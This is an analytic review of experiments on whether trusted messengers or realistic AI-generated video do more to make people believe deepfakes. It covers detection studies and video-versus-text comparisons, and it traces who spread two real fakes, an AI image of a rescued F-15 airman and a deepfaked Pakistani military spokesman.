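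A claim about working hours by Giuseppe Conte, leader of the Five Star Movement, raised average agreement from 5.19 to 6.08. Claims about the minimum wage by Elly Schlein, leader of the centre-left Democratic Party, and about Covid vaccination by a junior health minister had no significant effect on average. The 0.9-point rise does not measure Conte's influence alone, because the people who read his claim had seen the idea once before rating it and the control group had not, and familiar statements tend to seem truer. Giving the control group the same claim from an unnamed citizen would have separated the two effects.

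Reading Schlein's claim about the minimum wage moved people in opposite directions, which the average hides. It lowered agreement by about 0.6 points among people with the coldest feelings towards her party, but raised it by 0.4 among people with neutral feelings and by 1.45 among those with the warmest. These figures come from a straight line that Quaranta and Arrigoni fitted to the whole sample, so those at the extremes are the least certain. The pattern for working hours was similar. A politician who shares a fake may therefore convince many supporters and put off many opponents without changing the average. The politician could still do harm, because supporters are much more likely to be in the audience.

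Quaranta and Arrigoni also describe a cleaner comparison from the United States. In 2017, Swire-Thompson and colleagues showed people information either with Donald Trump's name or with no name. Republicans found it more credible with his name, and Democrats found it less credible.

### Borrowed voices

Very few source experiments have used deepfakes. The Russian university HSE (2026) reports one in which 61 people listened to AI-generated recordings of two celebrities, a doctor who supports Covid vaccination and an actress known for opposing it. At some point the doctor's voice called vaccination unnecessary and the actress's voice urged it, contradicting their real views. Half of the listeners supported vaccination and half opposed it, but both groups found the doctor's statements more persuasive and trustworthy than the actress's and were more willing to share them.

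The researchers also recorded the listeners' brain activity, looking for a signal called the N400 that appears about 400 milliseconds after something unexpected. The signal was clear when the doctor spoke against vaccination, and much weaker or absent when the actress contradicted herself. The listeners apparently noticed that the doctor's words were out of character but still rated them highly.

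The experiment used only one doctor and one actress, so it can't separate the effect of medical authority from that of voice, delivery or fame. It also included no unknown speaker. It suggests that a forger does better to imitate an expert than a film star, but that finding concerns the person imitated, not the person who shares the fake. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* mentions a related study by Xie and Li, in which 120 participants found AI-generated health news harder to detect when it came from an authoritative source.

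A speaker's credibility can be hard to control once people can see and hear the speaker. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes experiments in which participants judged a suspect's guilt after watching a deepfaked witness. The researchers first tried to vary the witness's credibility through accent. To their surprise, the witness seemed more reliable with an Indian accent than with a British one, and the Indian accent led to higher ratings of guilt. They then added a voiceover before the video that praised or undermined the witness. Undermining the witness did not make a warning that the video was fake more effective.

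### Sources and telling true from false

If names mostly make everything more believable, they won't help people tell true stories from false ones. The largest body of evidence on this is *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay that pools results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated the accuracy of true headlines and of headlines that fact-checkers had found false. On average, they rated the true ones as much more accurate (d = 1.12).

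Pfänder and Altay compared studies that displayed each headline's source with studies that did not. The gap between belief in true and false headlines was 0.22 smaller where the source was visible, but the margin of error ran from 0.47 smaller to 0.03 larger, so the difference may be chance. They found no significant difference in general scepticism either. Sources could still affect belief, because a BBC label that raises belief in true and false messages equally, as in Vaccari's experiment, would leave the gap unchanged.

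Another weakness is that the comparison is between different teams' studies, which also differed in their headlines, countries and rating scales. Pfänder and Altay accept that this prevents firm conclusions about cause.

### Following a leader on policy

Experiments on elite cues have a longer history, but most concern policies. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used the fact that Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, including abortion, guns and the minimum wage. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, one group read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and then gave their own view. The control group answered the same question with no mention of him. Republicans tended to move towards whatever position they had read, liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about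 politics were the most likely to follow.

Cues don't always have this much influence. In an experiment by Riggle and colleagues (1992), students judged imaginary candidates whose party and voting record varied. When students read about a single candidate, changing the party moved approval by 3 percent and changing the voting record moved it by 23 percent. When they read about two competing candidates, the party moved approval by 10 percent and the record by only 1 or 2. The party label apparently counted for more when students had to choose between sides.

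Tappin and Mckay (2026) say in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of party cues varies greatly with context. The usual explanation is that people rely on cues when they know little about a policy or don't want to think hard about it, but Tappin and Mckay describe the results of earlier tests of this idea as mixed. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites Mullinix (2015) as one reason to think that cues sometimes have little effect.

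A larger experiment tested whether arguments still persuade partisans when their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave American partisans 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and reported the results in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. This moved their attitudes, but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded participants who weren't told the leader's position. Rand said in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the leader's view and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence". In 2024, Brailey and Kelly re-ran the analysis with additional checks in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*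 and got the same result.

If fakes work the same way, a convincing video and a trusted messenger would each increase belief, and neither would cancel the other. A party leader who denounced a fake would then lower supporters' belief in it, but the fake would still have some effect on them. However, the experiment used written arguments, and participants learned only what the leader thought. In real life, party-friendly media usually supply justifications and talking points as well (MIT Sloan, 2023).

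### Why opinions may move more easily than beliefs about facts

The Trump experiment, like Zaller's theory, concerns policy, where adopting a trusted leader's view is a reasonable shortcut. It can't show that Republicans would have believed a false factual claim as readily as they changed their minds about wages. The radio host may know no more than his listeners about whether workers poured something into a reservoir, and they can check with a neighbour or another news site.

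Survey answers may also differ from what people believe. Someone who agrees with a policy after learning that his party's leader supports it has taken a side, which is all the question required. When he agrees with a false factual claim, he may also be taking a side, and he might answer differently if he had to bet on it.

The Italian experiment complicates this distinction. The claim about working hours was factual, yet it was the only one that moved the average. The vaccination claim was also factual, but there the politician had no clear effect. Quaranta and Arrigoni suggest that people already knew a lot about vaccination from years of media coverage, whereas few Italians could say offhand how their working week compares with Poland's. They also cite experiments by Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), who found that people rely more on a source's credibility when a message is hard to understand.

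A messenger's influence may therefore depend less on whether a claim concerns a policy or a fact than on whether people have anything else to go on. Nobody has background knowledge about an event that happened an hour ago, so a trusted messenger may count for more with a fake about it than in experiments with familiar falsehoods. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from three statements, each with a different politician. It also may not carry over to fake videos, which seem to supply their own proof in a way that a bare sentence does not.

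### What survey experiments leave out

Survey experiments give people far more time with a post than they usually spend on one in a feed. Vaccari's participants had to stay on the message for at least 30 seconds, and half of Sterrett's spent more than a minute on the article. People who scroll past a post in two seconds may never notice who shared it, so the experiments may overstate how much the sharer's name matters. The questions can also make the experiments understate it, because asking people whether something is accurate makes them think about accuracy, which they may not do at home.

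Other features probably lead the experiments to understate the effect. A name from a list is a poor substitute for a host someone has listened to every morning for ten years. Sterrett and colleagues suspect that a friend's recommendation would have more influence than a celebrity's. Real messengers also explain what a clip means and return to it the next day, whereas participants in these experiments see a falsehood once and answer immediately. These experiments therefore can't show whether the messenger's influence fades within a month, as it did at Yale.

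Random assignment also exposes people to messengers they would normally avoid, so the average effect includes opponents who would never have tuned in. For the radio host's 400,000 listeners, the effect on sympathisers is the relevant one. Ethics also limits the content, since researchers have to tell participants afterwards what was false and can't cause a panic about drinking water to study belief.

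### From ratings to believers

The experiments used different scales and comparisons, but d puts them roughly side by side.

| Comparison | Gap | Scale | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outlet's name against no source | 0.22 | 1 to 7 | 0.15 |
| BBC label against no source, false messages (Vaccari and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0 to 4 | about 0.2 |
| Associated Press against an unknown website (Sterrett and colleagues) | about 0.1 | 1 to 5 | about 0.1 |
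| Trusted sharer against distrusted sharer (Sterrett and colleagues) | about 0.3 | 1 to 5 | about 0.4 |
| Invented publisher, credible against not credible | 1.51 | 1 to 7 | 1.55 |

A trusted name adds between 0.1 and 0.2 compared with an unknown name or no name. The larger effects appear only when the comparison is with a messenger people distrust. In a separate pooled analysis of 18 experiments on social media posts in general, with 14,188 participants, cues about the source had a larger effect, about 0.4. In that analysis, cues of all kinds affected students twice as much as other people, so results from student samples may overstate the effect on the public.

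The worked example of expected believers assumed that an intermediary's vouching doubles the share of people who believe a realistic fake, from 15 percent to 30. If people's readiness to believe the fake follows a bell curve, and those above a certain point believe it, that increase takes a d of about 0.5. A d of 0.2, like that of the BBC label, would raise the share only to about 20 percent.

If 20 percent of the intermediary's audience believes the realistic fake, rather than 30 percent, the expected number of believers falls from 249,000 to 169,000. It would be 129,000 if the intermediary brought the larger audience but no extra belief, and 15,000 with no intermediary. Vouching therefore accounts for 40,000 believers and the larger audience for 114,000. If everyone in the audience were a sympathiser and the effect were 0.4, about 26 percent would believe the fake. Vouching would then add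 about 88,000 believers, still fewer than the 114,000 added by the larger audience.

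## Measuring what realism adds to belief

A trusted name adds only a little to belief in a falsehood (d between 0.1 and 0.2), so how real a fake looks could easily matter more. The main reason to think it does is the realism heuristic, set out in 2008 by the communication researcher Sundar, who argued that people trust video and sound more than print because video and sound resemble the real world more closely.

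To test the idea, some researchers show people a mix of synthetic and authentic clips and ask which is which. Others present the same falsehood as video and as text and compare how much people believe it. The two methods can give different results, because a viewer may notice that the water-plant video is AI-generated and still believe the accusation, or take it for real footage and assume the liquid is harmless.

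### Spotting generated clips

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production to judge whether 36 silent clips were real or AI-generated. Half were real. Participants were right 60 percent of the time. They recognised 79 percent of the AI-generated clips made by animating a still image, 49 percent of those that extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43 percent of those made from a written description alone. They correctly identified 64 percent of the real clips, but only 48 percent of the real clips of natural scenery.

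Viewers identified 43 percent of the text-to-video clips as AI-generated, but they also gave that label to 36 percent of the real clips. If they could not tell fakes from real footage, they would call 36 percent of the fakes AI-generated too. The right baseline is therefore 36 percent rather than 50, and the text-to-video clips came within seven points of it. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers leaned towards assuming clips were synthetic, but their figures imply that viewers called about 47 percent of clips synthetic, when half were. Each technique contributed only six clips, and each seems to have used a different AI model, so the ranking may reflect the models more than the techniques.

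Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested newer and older fakes on the same people, mostly students at technical universities. In each of 232 sessions, one person judged 30 silent five-second clips from three collections. Most fakes in CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2 alter or animate a person's face. The third collection, DF26, contains whole scenes of one person speaking, made by seven video models that companies released between July 2025 and March 2026. Viewers caught 74.5 percent of the fakes from CelebDF++, 69.8 percent from DeepSpeak v2 and 52.6 percent from DF26. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three collections, so they were not simply more inclined to call the DF26 clips real.

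Viewers called only 24 percent of the real clips in DF26 fake, so they could still tell real from fake much of the time, although Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6 percent as barely above chance. Detection also varied widely by model. Viewers caught 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, a commercial model, but only 25.2 percent of those that LTX 2.3, a free model, made by continuing from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake at almost the same rate. An earlier LTX model seems to have made the animated stills that Sarfraz's viewers found easiest to catch. The comparison is loose because the clips had different subjects, but the two papers appeared less than a year apart.

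Forgers can choose the model that works best, so the hardest fakes to spot matter more than the average. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested fakes that might cause a panic. They gave nine video models the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, with a description of what should happen next. Reviewers recognised 68.6 percent of the open-source models' clips as generated, but only 52.9 percent of the commercial models' clips and 40.7 percent of those from one commercial model, Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook 633 generated clips for real footage. The commercial models did worse at fooling people in DF26, but there they worked only from written descriptions. A real photograph of the place seems to help a current model a great deal, and anybody can photograph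 a city's water plant.

These tests probably overstate how often people notice fakes, because they warn people that some clips are fake, which a social media feed rarely does. They also remove the sound, which could make fakes easier or harder to spot.

### When people were better at it

Tests from a few years earlier were more reassuring. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants for *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022, revised 2024). In one, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. They were right 57 percent of the time with transcripts, 64 percent with silent video, 81 percent with audio alone and 86 percent with video and sound. The formats ranked in the same order among another 41,313 people who found the experiment through news coverage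 or search engines.

In a later experiment, Groh and colleagues made two new versions of each fake using tools from 2023, one with a voice actor and one with a synthetic voice trained on the president's own. Participants caught 83 percent of the fakes with voice actors and 72 percent of those with synthetic voices.

People were not reliably good at spotting fakes even then. Groh's team mention a 2021 study in which people did no better than chance on 11 face-swapped videos, and Shykula and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 56 studies in which human accuracy was near chance. Fakes of two presidents with familiar voices and gestures are probably easier to spot than most.

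The share of fakes people caught, minus the share of real clips they wrongly called fake, measures how well they could tell the two apart. A difference of zero means they could not tell fakes from real footage.

| Fakes | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents' speeches with synthetic voices, 2023 tools (Groh and colleagues) | 72% | 14% | 58 |
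| CelebDF++ (Shykula and colleagues) | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| All of DF26 (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 24% | 29 |
| Clips made from text (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 36% | 7 |
| LTX 2.3 continuing a real frame (Shykula and colleagues) | 25% | 24% | 1 |

Only the three rows from Shykula's team cover the same viewers under the same conditions, so the drop from 50 to 29 is the strongest evidence that fakes have become harder to spot. The last row shows how much the best fakes have improved.

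### Certainty and sharing

Failing to spot a fake may also affect whether people share it. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. After each clip, participants said whether AI had made it and how certain they were, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to share it with family or friends.

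Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time and 63.7 percent certain on average, but their certainty varied much less than their accuracy. The least accurate quarter were right 45 percent of the time and 62 percent certain, while the most accurate quarter were right 82 percent of the time and 67 percent certain. Xue and colleagues measured excess certainty by subtracting each person's accuracy from their certainty. People one standard deviation higher in excess certainty were 0.33 points more willing to share the clips. This link held for clips that people took to be real, but for clips they thought were AI-generated, more excess certainty went with less willingness to share.

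This fits the idea that realism works partly by getting more people to share a fake, because a lifelike fake leaves more people wrongly sure that it is real. *Seeing through the fake* (Shin, 2026) likewise found that people who thought a deepfake highly realistic were more likely to consider sharing it. Both results are correlations, though, and people who tend to be more certain may also tend to share more. Xue's team asked people whether each clip was real just before asking whether they would share it, which may have made their judgment affect sharing more than it would at home. The average willingness to share was also low, at 2.44, and the clips showed harmless scenes, so the results may not apply to a broadcaster deciding whether to run a video of a poisoned reservoir.

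### The same claim as video and as text

Most experiments have found that a falsehood is no more convincing as a deepfake than as text. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and found that people thought them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. In a follow-up task, people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading figure from their own party in a scandal, so party loyalty seems to have influenced what they took to be real.

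Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2022), in *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!*, tested 1,244 people in the Netherlands. They presented disinformation as text or as a deepfake, either alone or with a social media post in which a citizen endorsed or discredited it. The deepfake was less credible than authentic news on the same topic and no more persuasive than the text. This design comes close to testing realism and messenger together, but the messenger was an ordinary citizen, whose account might itself be fake, so the study can't show what a politician or broadcaster would have added.

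Later studies found similar results. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, found political disinformation no more credible as video than in other forms, whether the video was a deepfake or a *cheapfake* (a video altered with ordinary editing). PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment that gave people damaging invented stories about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, as audio, video or text. The deepfakes fooled some voters, but perhaps no more than the text did. But in at least one experiment, cited by Groh's team, people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or audio.

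Video lacks an advantage partly because it gives viewers more to check. In Groh's experiments, people could identify a fabricated speech much more easily from a video than from a transcript, because they relied more on how the president spoke than on what he said. A realistic format can therefore make a lie more or less believable, depending on how well the fake is made.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, measured how credible people find a post separately from whether they end up believing its claim, which most of these experiments treat as the same thing. They showed 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview, in which she spoke of the importance of Christian values, with an accurate caption. The other three groups read a false caption saying that she welcomed only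 Christian refugees from Ukraine. With that caption, one group saw the real interview, another saw a cheapfake with her words from other interviews edited in, and the third saw a deepfake in which she made a similar statement.

| | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
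| Cheapfake, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

All three scales run from 1 to 7. Weikmann and colleagues print the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but every comparison they report fits 2.73, so the last two digits were probably swapped. The deepfake was significantly less credible than any other version. Yet people who saw it were more likely than those who saw the accurate post to believe that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, and they thought less of her. The cheapfake affected belief at least as much. The real video with a false caption was the most credible of the three misleading posts, but its effects on belief and on her reputation were not statistically significant.

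The evidence on belief rests on a single question. There was no effect on belief in three other false statements, which were about the EU and its politicians in general. Some participants may simply have reported what they had just heard von der Leyen say, although the researchers tried to prevent this by putting the question at the end and mixing it with others. Even so, a video that people doubt can evidently still affect what they believe.

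### Whether the older results still hold

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fakes that now look crude. Weikmann's team ran their experiment in the spring of 2023 with a free face app and a voice imitator, and they acknowledge that a better deepfake might have been more credible and more misleading. The finding that deepfakes persuade no better than text could therefore mean either that video has no special power to persuade or that visible flaws cancelled out that power.

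Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, measured how much flaws in a video lower its credibility. They collected the data in 2023. They filmed an actor explaining how viruses work, then used AI to replace the face, the voice or both. The words stayed the same, so only the look and sound could affect the ratings. Among 365 American participants, the original scored 6.18 out of 7 for credibility and the version with a synthetic face and voice scored 5.64. Replacing only the face or only the voice had no significant effect. In an earlier experiment without AI, the researchers laid a faint copy of the picture over the real recording, and that alone lowered its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8.

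The gap of 0.54 points is a d of about 0.5, more than twice what the BBC's name added to a false WhatsApp message. This suggests that a forger would gain more by removing the flaws in a poor deepfake than by adding a trusted logo. But the gap is between a flawed fake and a perfect one, the largest improvement possible, and the script was a true, uncontroversial lesson given by an unknown presenter. People who thought the video had been altered rated it lower, whether or not it had been, and 14 percent of those who saw the untouched recording thought it was altered.

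The worked example of expected believers assumed that realism raises the share of believers from 10 percent to 15, which corresponds to a d of about 0.25. If realism had a d of 0.5, the share would rise to about 22 percent, while a trusted name with a d of 0.2 would raise it to only about 14 percent. By this rough measure, realism adds more believers than a trusted name does, but neither adds nearly as many as an audience 20 times larger would.

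Other evidence suggests that the best current fakes would achieve most of this gain. Weikmann's team cite studies in which people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as authentic videos. Groh's team cite research showing that people are more likely to believe that a real event happened after watching it than after reading about it. A fake that viewers can't tell from a recording should have the same advantage over text. The experiments from 2021 to 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a flawless fake can do. Comparing text with video from a current model would settle this, and the older results don't rule out a clear advantage for the video.

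Viewers also ask whether the person would really say such a thing, a defence that does not depend on how a video looks. In an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, participants found a highly realistic deepfake of a prominent Democrat much more credible when its message was plausible than when it was not. However, the implausible versions damaged the politician's standing more.

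### Fakes that people see through

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber, 2026) describes the experiments that are hardest to reconcile with any theory based on credibility. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Some watched an authentic political address and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

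In both countries, viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the authentic addresses but still thought less of the politician afterwards. The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician. Fact-checks made viewers believe the deepfakes even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi without finding it any more believable. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. The deepfakes did not change viewers' broader political opinions, such as what Americans thought of the riot.

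A small group of believers could produce part of this result. Average credibility can be low even if a minority of viewers believe the video completely and turn sharply against the politician. In Weikmann's experiment, the average rating of von der Leyen's integrity was 0.52 points lower after the deepfake. If one viewer in five believed it and nobody else changed their mind, the believers' ratings would have had to fall by an average of 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for a video made with a phone app. Weikmann's team also found that ratings of a post's credibility did not explain the false belief it left behind, which is some evidence that the two arise separately. They suggest that people still remember hearing the words in von der Leyen's voice after their doubts about the video have gone.

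Realism and vouching both work by raising belief, so if a fake can damage a reputation without convincing anyone, that kind of harm requires neither. A trusted messenger would still matter because it would bring an audience. A news programme that played the Pelosi clip to expose it would show it to more people than an anonymous account could, and the evidence on fact-checks suggests that the correction would not undo all the damage.

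This applies to only some harms. A video can leave an ugly impression of a person without convincing anyone that the event happened, but people don't panic-buy bottled water because of a video they think is fake. Panics, votes cast on a false report and payments to fraudsters depend on belief, so credibility is still the right thing to measure for those harms. Even the damage to reputations had mostly faded within a week, at least when no real campaign was repeating the message, though a week may be long enough for a clip that appears two days before a vote.

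### Messengers and realism in the same study

Few researchers have varied both the messenger and the quality of a fake in the same project. Shen, Kasra and colleagues (2019), in *Fake images*, varied the messenger but not the quality. They placed forged photographs in mocked-up news pages and social media posts, and varied whether the source was trusted, such as the *New York Times*, whether the post had been reshared by a trusted intermediary such as the broadcaster NPR or a less trusted one such as BuzzFeed, and how many likes and shares it had. Most of these cues had no significant effect on how credible people found the picture, but viewers' internet skills, photo-editing experience and existing views on the issue made a difference.

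This study counts against the idea of vouching because it tests an intermediary directly and uses a picture instead of a bare sentence. According to UC Davis, however, the 3,476 participants mostly gave the pictures low ratings, even under the name of a well-known news organisation. A trusted name may not make a photograph believable if it already looks wrong, but it might help more when people can find no fault with the picture.

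*Assessing the perceived credibility of deepfakes* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing the effects of source and realism. It reports two experiments with 518 participants, each varying three features with two versions of each. One experiment varied the information a platform shows around a deepfake: the source's follower count, the video's popularity and its description. The other varied the video's definition, length and editing. Sources were more credible when they had more followers, and videos were more credible when they were more popular. High-definition deepfakes deceived people more than low-definition ones, and traces of editing were harder to notice in videos longer than 30 seconds.

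Both sides of the argument therefore get some support, but the experiments can't establish whether the source or realism matters more. Source cues and video features were apparently tested in separate experiments, so the results don't show whether a popular account can make up for a poor video, or a sharp video for an unknown account. Follower count is also a weak measure of trust, because people may follow a celebrity without believing what they say about the water supply. And definition is only one part of realism, since a sharp video can still show a hand with six fingers.

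### What a decisive experiment would vary

A decisive experiment would give everyone the same false claim and vary who passes it on and how it looks, in every combination. The messenger could be someone the participant trusts, distrusts or, for comparison, doesn't know. Researchers would have to ask participants beforehand whom they trust, as Sterrett's team did. The claim could appear as plain text, a crude fake or the best fake a current model can make. Researchers should also confirm that a separate group of viewers can't tell the best fake from real footage.

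The most informative result would be how realism and the messenger's identity combine. A flawless video might convince people whoever posts it, so the messenger would matter less as fakes improve. The messenger could also matter more, because people who can't judge a video by looking at it can rely only on who vouches for it. The first outcome would favour measures that make fakes less realistic or mark them as synthetic. The second would mean that trusted intermediaries become more important as the tools improve, even if they matter only modestly now.

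To measure what realism adds to belief, researchers should ask participants separately whether they think the video is authentic, whether they believe the claim, and what they think of the person it shows. The experiment should use several claims, because a single video may succeed or fail for reasons specific to it. Some participants should answer without any mention of fakes. Researchers should repeat the questions after a week and a month, since both the harm to reputations and the advantage of a trusted source have faded over such periods.

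Such an experiment would need about 780 people in each group, or roughly 7,000 for the nine combinations, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a trusted name increases belief in a flawless fake by 0.2 standard deviations more than in a crude one. In Jin's experiments, if each participant saw one version, at most about 65 people saw each. The experiment should also include a second group of participants, made up of editors and politicians' staff, who decide whether to pass each version on, because realism may matter most through them.

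## Tracing who carried a particular fake

Experiments can show how much a trusted name or a lifelike picture adds to belief, but not who carried a given fake to the people who saw it. To find that out, someone has to reconstruct the fake's history, in roughly this order:

1. Find the first post. Look for the oldest copy, and check whether the account that posted it made the fake or copied it from somewhere else. If the fake alters authentic footage, find the original too.
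2. Date each jump in reach. Note when views or shares rose sharply, and treat each platform, broadcaster and mailing list separately.
3. Identify who caused each jump. Someone who shared the fake after the rise had begun can't have started it.
4. Record what role that person or outlet played, including what they wrote alongside the fake and what they could have known.
5. Estimate what the reach would have been without them.
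6. Check whether the audience believed the fake, using surveys or behaviour where possible and comments where nothing better exists.
7. Record any correction, with its time, its author and its form. A deleted post, a silently edited headline and a public apology are different things.

The hardest part is estimating how far a fake would have spread without a particular carrier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fake draws 1,000 views in its first hour, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third. A governor then reposts it, and it draws 40,000 in the fourth. If it had kept doubling, it would have drawn 8,000 in that hour, so the governor seems to account for 32,000 views. But at that pace it would have passed 40,000 views an hour by its seventh hour anyway. The governor therefore caused most of the views if a correction arrives in the fifth hour, but mostly brought forward views that were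 already coming if the correction takes two days.

Few fakes keep doubling for long, so this method probably understates the governor's share of the blame. Subtracting every view of the governor's post overstates it, because some viewers would have seen the fake elsewhere.

### Four roles

| Role | What the person does | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived sharer | Passes on a fake, believing it is real | Removes or corrects it when told |
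| Indifferent sharer | Passes on a fake without caring whether it is real | Keeps it up after a correction, or says openly that truth doesn't matter |
| Maker | Creates or commissions the fake | Admits it, or published the earliest copy |
| Denier | Calls authentic evidence fake | Forensic tests or other witnesses confirm the evidence |

Realism mainly helps a fake get past people who want to be accurate. The case for making fakes less convincing is therefore stronger if most of the influential people who share them are deceived than if most don't care about accuracy.

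The evidence often fits more than one role. Someone who didn't care whether a post was true may delete it out of embarrassment, and someone who believed it may leave it up because nobody has told them it is fake.

### A rescued airman

In early April 2026, Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E fighter, and US forces rescued its two crew members in separate missions. On 5 April, hours after President Trump announced the second rescue, a picture appeared on X of a smiling man in combat uniform holding an American flag, surrounded by other troops, although the military had released no photographs.

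Duke (2026), in *Image Does NOT Show American F-15 Crew Member After Rescue From Iran*, found the picture on a pro-Trump account called @MissyIsMaga, with an Easter greeting and praise for "the honorable Colonel". MEAWW's *Is the viral image depicting a US colonel’s rescue real?* quotes the account's owner as saying they had copied the picture and thought it was real. The earliest post that fact-checkers discuss is therefore probably not the maker's. According to Briceño (2026), in *These photos of F-15 airmen being rescued from Iran aren’t real*, a detection tool indicated that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had probably generated the picture, which may identify the software but not the person who used it.

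Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted the picture with the words "This is so awesome". According to *Fake AI Photo of F-15 Crew Rescue in Iran* (2026), the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, and a New York congressman, Mike Lawler, also shared it. All three later deleted their posts, Abbott and Paxton after X users attached a note saying the picture was probably AI-generated. All three seem to have been deceived by the picture when they shared it.

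Abbott had 1.4 million followers, and users reshared the picture more than 21,000 times, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Republicans Get Roasted After Being Duped by AI War Slop*, but the politicians' share of that total is unclear. The largest recorded audience for a single post was more than 791,000 views, for one by John Bolaris, a realtor and television meteorologist who posted the picture separately. Some of those viewers may have trusted him from television, but others probably didn't know who he was.

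The picture was not especially realistic. Two researchers at Northwestern University pointed out an apparent extra finger, a flag patch in the wrong place on a uniform, and stripes that did not fold as they would on a real flag. A month earlier, Abbott had been fooled by something less realistic when he reposted a clip from the combat game War Thunder, believing it showed a US warship shooting down an Iranian aircraft.

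John McGuire, a Virginia congressman and former Navy SEAL, is harder to classify. Cville Right Now reported that he used the picture in a campaign newsletter three days after the others were criticized for sharing it. A spokesperson acknowledged it was "not real" and declined to say more. McGuire or his staff may have missed the news, or may not have minded that the picture was fake.

Many people apparently mistook the picture for a photograph. The rescue it depicted did happen, though, so they were wrong only about how it looked. The case shows that prominent people pass on fakes without checking them, but it shows little about harm.

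### A spokesman's confession

A fake with more serious content circulated during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May, the day after India launched missile strikes, a video appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, regretfully confirming the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets.

According to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*, the footage came from a press conference on 27 December 2024, and the voice was most likely AI-generated. On 9 May, Chatterjee reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that Hany Farid had also found mismatches between the voice and the mouth, which suggested that someone had altered the lips to fit the new words.

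Alt News found that four Indian outlets had treated the confession as real on or around 8 May. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip, and the *Times of India*, the *Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* ran reports on it. Three of the four later removed their coverage. The *Times of India* rewrote its headline and text, but the old headline remained in the web address. The outlets were probably deceived, since they withdrew or rewrote their reports, but readers who had already seen the story may never have learned that it was false.

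The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) that the two most successful posts of the video on X had 824,800 and 365,000 views by 14 May. Both came from verified accounts, and neither carried a corrective note from users. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) names a journalist, a television channel and a Hindu nationalist influencer among those who shared the video.

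Some carriers in this conflict said openly that they did not care about the truth. Khan and colleagues quote an X post by Jaipur Dialogues, an account with more than 460,000 followers: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Alt News found that the Jaipur Dialogues YouTube channel shared the spokesman's video. Its managers may well have believed the clip, but by their own rule they would have shared it anyway. They might have shared a more obvious fake just as readily.

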